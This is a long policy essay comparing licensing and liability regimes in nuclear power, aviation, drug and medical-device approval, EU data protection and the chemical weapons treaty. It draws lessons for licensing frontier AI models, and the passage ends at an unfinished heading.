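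Ted Nordhaus thinks regulation was a leading cause. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he argues that costs jumped twice, each time after regulators stopped issuing licences and rewrote their standards. The first jump followed a 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews. Reactors then cost about 25 per cent more and took over two years longer. He adds that the benefits were tiny, since people near Three Mile Island received on average about a sixth of the radiation of a chest X-ray. Other rules had better grounds. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as a reason for some of them, and says it is unknown whether the new standards were worth their cost.

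Regulation probably caused a large but unmeasured part of the increase, and changing the rules halfway through probably did more damage than strict rules from the start would have done. American reactors have had a good safety record since 1979. But utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal, whose air pollution kills people every year, so some of the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

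### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and President Trump have since tried to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 capped some of the fees the NRC charges applicants, which can reach tens of millions of dollars, according to Pielke. It also directed the agency to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, required what the NRC describes as a "wholesale revision" of the rules and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

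In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a third licensing route for any type of reactor. The NRC (2026) acknowledges that the older routes assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to request exemptions. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) traces the change to an instruction from Congress in 2019. The process took seven years, even though the NRC finished almost two years early.

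That September the agency also proposed looser, more risk-based rules for both existing and new plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). An October rule lets applicants reuse test results from reactors that the energy or defence departments have already approved, but they must still identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

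Another October rule changes the hearings on public challenges to a licence. These often took years because they waited for the technical review to end. They will now run alongside the review, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This looks like an improvement because it shortens the wait without lowering the standard a reactor must meet.

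Narrowing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, is riskier. Under a rule announced in November, the panel will concentrate on new designs and serious safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NuScale review supports both a broad role and a narrower one. The NRC found that the panel's advice had improved the review, and that steering the panel towards the riskiest parts of the design had helped.

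Nobody will know for years whether these reforms affect safety, because the reactors have to run first. They already show how much a licensing system depends on the government in power. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025. Germany, by contrast, decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, which led investors to claim compensation, and closed its last reactors in 2023. A treaty that only required each country to have an AI regulator would allow policy changes this large.

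### Who pays for an accident?

Investors in the 1950s hesitated to build reactors because one accident could have bankrupted them, and insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry would have to pay. Today each American reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about costs above that sum. It renewed the arrangement in March 2024 for another 40 years.

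The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 spread a similar bargain to other countries. The operator must pay for damage even if it did nothing wrong, and must hold insurance or other funds to cover those payments. In return, victims can't sue its suppliers, and national law may cap the total the operator owes. Under the current version of the Paris Convention, the cap can't be lower than €700 million.

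Those sums are small compared with the cost of a major accident. Japan sets no cap, and the owner of the Fukushima plant has paid over 10 trillion yen (about $70 billion) in compensation since the meltdowns of 2011, but only because the government lent it the money. A cap therefore has less effect on who pays than it seems to, since a bankrupt operator can't pay either. But it does weaken the operator's financial reason to be careful, so the bargain is reasonable only if licensing, backed by good state inspection, makes up for that.

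Frontier AI firms could ask for the same deal. If Larkfield and five rivals each had to contribute $20 billion after an accident at any one of them, the total of $120 billion would cover little more than 1 per cent of the $10 trillion accident described earlier. Sharing the bill might be more useful for giving the firms a reason to watch each other. American nuclear utilities set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. A liability cap without licensing would be the worst combination, because the public would carry the risk and have no say over it.

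### How aviation divides the work

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs international civil aviation and has 193 parties. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards for matters such as pilot licences, accident investigation and the airworthiness of aircraft. National regulators, not ICAO, certify aircraft and license airlines. Article 33 of the convention requires each country to recognise another's airworthiness certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

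ICAO can change its standards without a new treaty. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of countries object. A country that can't or won't comply must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. This keeps almost every country in the system, though rules vary somewhat between countries.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited the national regulators. It can't punish a bad regulator, but other countries can keep out the airlines it oversees. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating, which stopped Thai airlines from adding American routes until 2025. The airlines lost business because of their own government's failings, which gave them a strong reason to press for a better regulator. Nuclear safety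 has no comparable penalty, because a power station doesn't need access to other countries to operate.

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate. The manufacturer and the regulator agree at the start which rules apply, and for a large airliner those rules normally stay fixed for five years. The manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design complies. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says this can take five to nine years. Separate approvals cover the factory and each finished aircraft.

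Regulators can define "safe enough" fairly precisely. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. When regulators devised this limit, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. A new design should do no worse, which allows one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic faults, each may occur at most once per billion hours.

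No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers estimate its failure rate from those of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

Countries usually speed up the approval of foreign aircraft designs through mutual recognition agreements, such as the one between the United States and the EU that took effect in 2011. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the checking, and the other regulator accepts its findings or rechecks selected parts. Without these agreements, an airliner would need dozens of full reviews.

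Flying has become very safe under this system. Barnett and Reig, who study airline safety, estimated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and training contributed, so certification isn't the only cause. Fares also fell over those decades, which suggests that strict licensing need not ruin an industry. But licensing has probably slowed some innovation. Many light aircraft still use engines designed in the 1950s, partly because the market is too small to repay the cost of certifying new ones.

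### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Regulators let manufacturers do many of the checks themselves. In the United States, the FAA authorises a group of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by itself. It acted on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, but the FAA's specialists did not get a full, updated safety assessment. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty reading made the software force the nose down repeatedly.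 Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An international team of regulators concluded later in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Commercial pressure contributed to this. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a reason to present the new software as a minor change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees who did checks for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

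Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent the 737 MAX crashes, which cost the company over $20 billion, while a second sensor reading would have cost very little. Managers can misjudge a risk even when their shareholders will pay for it. Mutual recognition spread the mistake to other countries, which had largely relied on the FAA's approval. China and the EU then helped correct it by grounding the MAX before the United States did, and the EU did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

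In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software and protects their employees who do checks for the FAA, but still lets the FAA delegate those checks. After a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025. That limit is about as close as either industry has come to pacing, and the FAA could impose it because Boeing needed its approval to sell the planes.

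The White House pledge of 2026, under which AI firms hire their own auditors, is weaker than the system that failed at Boeing, because the FAA could at least refuse a certificate. Embedded evaluators would be an improvement if someone other than the firm paid them and the firm had to tell them whenever it made a model more powerful after their assessment.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, looks to existing international bodies for parts of an AI regime, but notes that nuclear experts have warned against copying the IAEA. One reason is that nuclear accounting relies on material that can't be copied. Larkfield's model, with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a phone. If a thief copied it, Larkfield would still have the original, so an inventory would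 find nothing missing.

Chips are a better match for plutonium. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An international agency could count Larkfield's 100,000 chips much as the IAEA counts fuel rods, although knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. The agency wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe, just as the IAEA doesn't license reactors. A body that approved models worldwide, as some supporters of an "IAEA for AI" seem to want, would go well beyond anything that exists for nuclear power.

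A threshold based on computation would also need regular revision, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take only about 10^24 two years later. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal to revise the threshold at an annual meeting and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. ICAO's process for updating standards would suit this better than renegotiating a treaty, but an ICAO standard usually takes about two years, which is still too slow.

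AI also has no equivalent of one failure per billion hours, because nobody has a list of the ways a model can fail, let alone a rate for each. Engineers also can't rely on backups in the same way, because two copies of the same model share nearly all of their faults. If even one fault in 100 affects both of the systems in the earlier example, they fail together about once in 10 million hours instead of once in 10 billion. Using one copy of a model to check another may therefore add little safety.

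Regulators could still license AI. The United States issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, long before anyone could calculate such probabilities, and inspectors relied on drawings and basic tests. An early AI licence would be evidence of careful work, but it would give much less assurance of safety than an aircraft certificate does today. Learning as aviation did, by investigating thousands of crashes, would also be risky, because a single AI accident could kill far more people than a plane crash.

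The difference in speed may matter most to the firms. NuScale applied for its certificate before Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models, and received it less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. A 42-month review of everything Larkfield sells would lower the firm's value from $1,000 billion to about $673 billion under the earlier formula, and any model under review would be obsolete before anyone could use it. Reviews of AI models would have to take weeks, so regulators would need to understand the firm and its methods before each model arrived.

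Both industries also had to decide whether new rules should apply to work already under way. American nuclear regulators applied them, and costs rose sharply. Aviation regulators mostly fix the rules in advance, which protects investment but keeps old standards in use. Boeing had the MAX certified as a change to an aircraft from 1967, which let it avoid a modern requirement for cockpit warnings. For Larkfield, a sensible compromise would be to fix the ordinary tests on the day training starts and let the regulator add new ones only for a specific and serious danger. Aviation regulators have a similar power, which they use to order repairs to aircraft they have already certified.

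## What did drug approval and data protection law do to innovation?

Medicine provides better evidence than nuclear power or aviation of how much licensing reduced innovation. Most nuclear and aviation rules changed for the whole industry at once, so their effect is hard to isolate. In medicine, regulators have sometimes relaxed the rules for one group of products and left similar ones alone, so economists could compare the patents, products and new firms that followed in each group.

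### How a drug reaches the market

An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company pays for the tests, which usually go in this order.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The company looks for signs of poisoning before any person takes the drug | One to several years |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take it, mainly to find a safe dose | Several months |
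| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Several months to two years |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take it or a comparison treatment | One to four years |
| Review | The FDA studies the results and decides | Target of six or ten months |

About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials reaches the market. The FDA can still order more studies of a drug or withdraw it after approval.

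In return, a successful company gets some years without competition from copies. A patent lasts 20 years from the application, which companies usually file soon after the discovery, so testing uses up much of it. Since 1984, American law has given back half the time spent on human trials and all the time spent in review, up to five years. If a drug needs three years of laboratory work after the patent application, seven years of trials and one year of review, the company has nine years of patent left and gets back four and a half, for a total of 13.5.

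The FDA also grants periods of exclusive sale that don't depend on patents. They last five years for a drug with a new active ingredient, seven for a rare-disease drug and twelve for a biological medicine. Companies have paid user fees since 1992, and the fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. The fees pay for extra reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide on applications by set dates.

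Most of these rewards suit a product that sells for decades. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so Larkfield would gain little from 13.5 years of exclusive sale but a great deal from a quick decision.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, the FDA had 180 days to block a drug, and only on grounds of safety. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but the scandal helped Congress pass stricter rules. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The new rules also removed the FDA's deadline and gave it control over human trials.

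Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the new law. Using figures for 1948 to 1962, Peltzman fitted the equation

new drugs in a year = −2,990 + 471X + 46P − 0.67N

X is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold, and P is the logarithm of spending on doctors. Both are averaged over a three-year period centred two years earlier. N is the number of new drugs introduced from 1945 to the year before. A bigger market leads companies to develop more drugs, and each drug already on sale leaves less room for another.

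The equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law, then tested whether the missing drugs would have been worth having. If doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. By this test, the lost benefits of effective drugs were much greater than the waste avoided, and the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

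Fifteen yearly observations are a weak basis for an eight-year forecast. The number of new drugs per year had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In the equation, market conditions explain that fall, and the forecast is for a recovery. If the number would not have recovered even without the law, perhaps because researchers had used up the easy discoveries, the law reduced new drugs by about 11 a year instead of 25.

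A comparison with Britain provides a partial check on Peltzman's equation. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54 per cent relative to Britain. Peltzman's equation implies a fall of 66 per cent for the same years. British firms also dropped some drugs they could no longer hope to sell in America, so the comparison probably understates the law's effect. The law probably caused a large part of the decline.

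Whether patients lost much is harder to determine. Peltzman's test assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which is difficult when many patients recover anyway. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine older drugs, and by 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman's article also leaves out drug safety, which a separate study covers.

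A later reassessment, *Peltzman Revisited*, shows that more innovation doesn't always mean greater benefit to consumers. When the FDA made it easier to sell generic copies after 2017, the incentive to invent new drugs weakened, but consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost. It also finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a vaccine by a year during a pandemic does far more harm than delaying another hay fever drug.

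### Faster review and one bad drug

The user fees introduced in 1992 sped up drug review, which made it possible to estimate the harm slower review had done. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

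Philipson and colleagues converted economic benefits, including drug companies' profits, into life-years, so the gains are not a count of patients who lived longer. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimates those benefits at $14 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 a life-year, $31 billion equals 310,000 life-years.

The estimate of harm is weaker still, because it relies on reports to the FDA from people who suspect that a drug hurt someone, and many cases never reach the agency. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths from heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers in a Californian health system. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide,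 about 44 per cent of them fatal.

A critic later put these figures into Philipson's calculation. At 16.2 lost years each, 39,000 to 62,000 deaths amount to 627,000 to 998,000 lost life-years. The loss from Vioxx alone would exceed the entire gain from faster review.

Another FDA official objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a model full of assumptions. The bigger doubt is whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If the FDA had approved it a year later, patients would have avoided only about a year's worth of the harm. Still, one mistake with a popular product can cancel the benefits of many good decisions. A few years of harmless AI releases would therefore be poor evidence that a quick licensing review was safe enough.

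### Long trials and missing research

Drugs that were never developed don't appear in any data, so Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for indirect evidence of them in cancer research. A company usually has to show that its cancer drug extends life, so the length of a trial depends heavily on how long patients survive. In one pair of prostate cancer studies, a drug company funded a three-year trial for advanced disease, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for early disease.

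If a company applied for its patent on the day a trial began, it would have 17 years of patent protection left after the three-year trial and two years left after the 18-year trial. The maximum extension would raise the two years only to seven.

Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records. They counted nearly 12,000 trials open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer and about 500 aimed at prevention. According to The Journalist's Resource, research investment is 8.7 per cent lower when the share of patients alive after five years is ten percentage points higher.

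Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, so Budish and colleagues ran two further tests. The first looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that a drug will probably extend life. For leukaemias and lymphomas, this is often the white blood cell count (American Economic Association, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?*, 2015). Trials for these cancers can be short even if patients live long, and companies didn't neglect patients with better prospects. The second test found that long trials put off private investors more than they put off public funders.

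Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion, because of long delays before drugs could be sold. This assumes that shorter trials would have had much the same effect on other cancers as they did on blood cancers, which nobody can check directly. The study also can't show how much of the loss comes from patents running during trials and how much from impatient managers. Regulators don't cause all of the delay, because careful doctors would want evidence that a drug improves survival even if no law required it.

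Extra protection might restore some of the incentive. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a November 2026 review, describes a model in which three more years of protection for the riskiest medical devices raises development effort for the EU market by about 13 per cent. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

Surrogate endpoints can also mislead. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed the growth of tumours, then revoked that approval in 2011 after further trials found no gain in survival. Laboratory tests for dangerous AI abilities can mislead in the same way because they are surrogates too.

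### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device in a new category spends 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that follow it, or about 28 months rather than 21. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for going first.

FDA approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell when the agency published clear guidelines. Much of the delay seems to come from companies and reviewers not knowing what an application should contain, rather than from regulators needing more time to understand new technology.

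Stern estimates that the delay costs about 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies seem to avoid it. According to Fierce Biotech, private firms with revenues below $500 million made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the truly new ones. Small firms may have other reasons to let someone else go first. The approval times also exclude devices that companies abandoned before approval.

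A frontier AI firm would nearly always be the first applicant, because each new model may have abilities that no regulator has assessed. Stern's result suggests that publishing the tests and evidence requirements in advance would save time without lowering the standard.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and approval costs a company $75 million on average. For a Class II device, the company usually shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. Both cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms. For a Class I device, registering the factory is generally enough.

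Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened after the FDA moved types of medical device down a regulatory class. Rogers compared each type with similar types that stayed in their class, and found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the change.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more a year | 62% more, but not statistically reliable in the preferred comparison |
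| Firms entering for the first time | 600% more, counting applications to the FDA | 72% more, counting patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm | No reliable change, though hospital admissions may have risen | 61–71% fewer hospital admissions |

The 600 per cent increase was from a low base. A typical device type went from attracting one new firm every ten years to attracting about seven. Companies also submitted more new devices after a move from Class III to Class II, with a rise of about 850 per cent among those with the least experience of FDA delays and 50 per cent among the most experienced. Soft contact lenses were among the devices that changed class, and the change led to a patent worth an estimated $930 million and to the Acuvue brand.

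Surprisingly, patients came to less harm after the FDA stopped reviewing Class II devices. Rogers attributes this to companies becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, a firm could often use FDA clearance as a defense in court if its device was Class II, but not if it was Class I. The safety gains came mostly from large firms, which have assets to lose. Safety didn't change when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that lacked this legal defense.

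The evidence has limits. The FDA moved only 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and it chose types it already thought fairly safe. The price result covers 15 types. The harm figures come from reports to the FDA, the kind of data that missed most of the suspected Vioxx deaths. However, Rogers got similar results after adjusting for how often doctors used some of the devices.

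The results also depend on how long a device type has existed. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making it less safe once it has existed for about 30 years, and moving it from Class II to Class I after about 63. Relaxing the rules earlier can raise the risk, because companies are still learning how the device fails. Frontier AI models are much younger than 30 years, and the newest ones differ a good deal from those of two years ago. The study therefore supports starting with strict review and loosening it as evidence builds up.

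It also suggests that a licence should not protect a firm from lawsuits, at least over accidents it could afford to pay for. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) proposes weakening that protection for devices on the FDA's fast track and supervising them more closely during and after the programme.

### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal information. Lawmakers passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires no licence or test before an app launches, but a developer who breaks it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

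Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps, previously about 200,000 a quarter, fell by 47 per cent.

Most of the apps that left had few users, so their departure probably did little harm. The apps that were never launched matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. Suppose developers would have launched 100 apps, 10 of which would have become popular, but a law halves the number of launches. If developers could predict success, they would drop the 50 weakest apps and keep all 10 popular ones. If success were pure luck, five of the popular ones would be lost. The NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports a result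 close to pure luck, with the number of successful new apps falling by more than 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of launches.

Janßen and colleagues then modelled the app market and estimated that fewer launches eventually reduce the benefit to users by 32 per cent. The figure does not include privacy benefits that users fail to notice. Apps became less intrusive, though that trend had started before the law.

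The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. GDPR covers any company in the world that handles the data of people in the EU, so it applied to nearly all apps. Google was also tightening its own store rules in 2018. Janßen and colleagues answer that launches fell by about half on Apple's store too. They also cite their survey of 650 German developers, in which one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided against launching one. The Apple comparison covers only new apps, so the estimate of how many apps left the store is less certain.

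### French firms that stay small

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms with new patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand rose in their export markets, firms of most sizes innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow.

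Aghion and colleagues calculate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and lower innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to cut yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. The drop near the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figure depends on their model of how firms grow. It also leaves out any benefit to workers from the rules.

Minor improvements declined but major inventions didn't, probably because a firm that is going to take on the extra duties wants to grow well past 50 employees.

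A compute threshold could have a similar effect. If stricter rules begin at 10^25 operations, a firm has a good reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24, and a firm that exceeds the threshold has a reason to go far beyond it. Increasing duties in several small steps would weaken both incentives but would be harder to administer.

There is still little direct evidence of how AI rules affect innovation. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban and of the AI Act proposal, described earlier, measured share prices and revenue instead. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, which is too recent for us to learn much from patents or new firms. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ban and then recovered, while more people used tools that get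 around such blocks. Their finding is about users who briefly lost a product, so it doesn't show much about the firms that build models.

### Can strict rules spur innovation?

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to innovate, sometimes enough to cover the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. For example, if a pollution limit costs a factory $10 million a year, but in meeting it the engineers discover a process that saves $12 million a year, the factory ends up $2 million a year better off.

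One natural objection is that a profitable factory would have looked for the $12 million anyway. Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited time and information, and a rule draws their attention to waste they had overlooked. This surely happens sometimes, but it is unclear how often.

Rules seem to change what firms invent. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that the EU's carbon market had raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10 per cent among the firms it covered, without reducing their other patents. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their environmental costs rose, but did not obtain more patents. Aghion and colleagues found a shift in France towards labour-saving inventions, as one would expect when employing people becomes more expensive.

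The idea that the rules pay for themselves has less support. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson estimated in 2012 that American air-quality rules had lowered the productivity of polluting factories by about 2.6 per cent, though society may still have gained from the cleaner air. A few examples from medicine are more favourable. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* cites British drug regulation in the twentieth century as a good influence on innovation, but warns that cause and effect are hard to establish in this field.

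Rogers's results complicate the hypothesis, because inventors of a device type became roughly twice as likely to mention safety in a patent after the FDA removed its Class II rules and the threat of lawsuits grew. A firm that must pay for accidents has a reason to look for any method that prevents them. If it must instead follow a fixed procedure, it has a reason to do so as cheaply as possible.

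For AI, this favours rules about results over rules about methods. A licence that required strong evidence that a model resists misuse would reward a firm for inventing better safeguards. A cap on computing power would also encourage innovation, as the Porter hypothesis predicts, but it would work against the treaty because firms would look for ways to build more capable models with less computation.

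### Less innovation, later innovation and safer innovation

Researchers mostly count products or patents, and these counts don't always show what a rule did. Suppose companies introduce ten new drugs a year. A rule that stops two of them lowers the count to eight, whether those two are good or poisonous. A rule that delays every drug by a year lowers the count only in the first year, although patients get each new drug a year late for as long as the rule lasts. Peltzman's 25 missing drugs a year could therefore include useful medicines, useless ones and perhaps another thalidomide, and we can't tell from the count how many there were of each.

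The market for stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, shows all three effects. Until recently, the FDA required a large randomised trial for a new stent, while European approval often needed only laboratory tests or a small trial without a comparison group. An LSE summary of research by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town reports that European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Of the European products, 81 per cent never reached the United States, and the rest arrived almost a year later.

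Americans had no access to four-fifths of the stent products sold in Europe, but those products made up only 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors used, so the loss was much smaller than it looks. European patients also faced more uncertainty about how well their stents worked. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) find patterns that suggest the stricter American tests gave doctors valuable information but also raised entry costs and lengthened delays.

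A stent that arrives a year late is still useful, but frontier models become outdated so quickly that delaying them can reduce innovation, even if the regulator eventually approves everything it reviews.

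## How did treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer bind private industry?

The rules on medicines and apps came from national governments or the EU, but most of the world has agreed to limit companies through the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Under the Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit ordinary commercial factories. The 1987 Protocol led to the end of a billion-dollar line of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Large American manufacturers came to support both treaties, mostly because they expected to do better with them than without them.

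### Which chemicals the weapons treaty covers

Most ingredients of chemical weapons also have lawful uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be turned into mustard gas in a single reaction. The treaty therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose. A company may make a toxic chemical for peaceful use, in an amount that fits that use, but not as a weapon. The ban also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written.

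Inspectors need something more concrete, so the treaty sorts known chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group for ordinary organic chemicals. The figures here come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress.

| Group | Example | Yearly amount a plant must report | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest visit |
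|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no commercial use | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: heavy commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

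For most of these chemicals, the threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for reporting. It is ten times the reporting threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. Companies that use a Schedule 2 chemical without making it must also report it, so the duty can reach firms that do not consider themselves chemical manufacturers.

Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). British officials collect this information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most toxic chemicals also needs a licence.

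Early estimates of the burden were much too high. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to cover 200 to 300 American plants under Schedule 2, about 1,000 under Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 others. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joe Biden put the numbers at fewer than 35, about 100 and up to 1,800. Biden wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, which gave him a reason to choose low figures, but exemptions for industries such as plastics probably explain part of the drop.

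### Routine inspections

A team of inspectors looks at the equipment, takes samples and checks production records. No Schedule 2 or 3 site receives more than two routine visits a year. For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemicals together, there is also a limit for each country:

yearly inspections ≤ 20 or 3 + 5% of declared sites, whichever is smaller

A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year. By Biden's figures, the United States had about 1,900 sites, so its limit was 20 a year, and inspectors would visit an average site about once every 95 years.

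The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, covering 11 Schedule 1 sites, 42 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 137 plants making other chemicals (OPCW, 2025). The inspectors spent 2,223 working days on them, or about 11 per site, roughly what a team of five would spend in two days.

It is hard to say how much illegal production these visits deter. The best-known violator since 1997 is the Syrian government, which joined the treaty in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. At the end of 2024, the OPCW was still trying to establish the full extent of Syria's weapons programme. A similar system for AI might keep companies within the rules but miss a secret military project.

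### Challenge inspections and managed access

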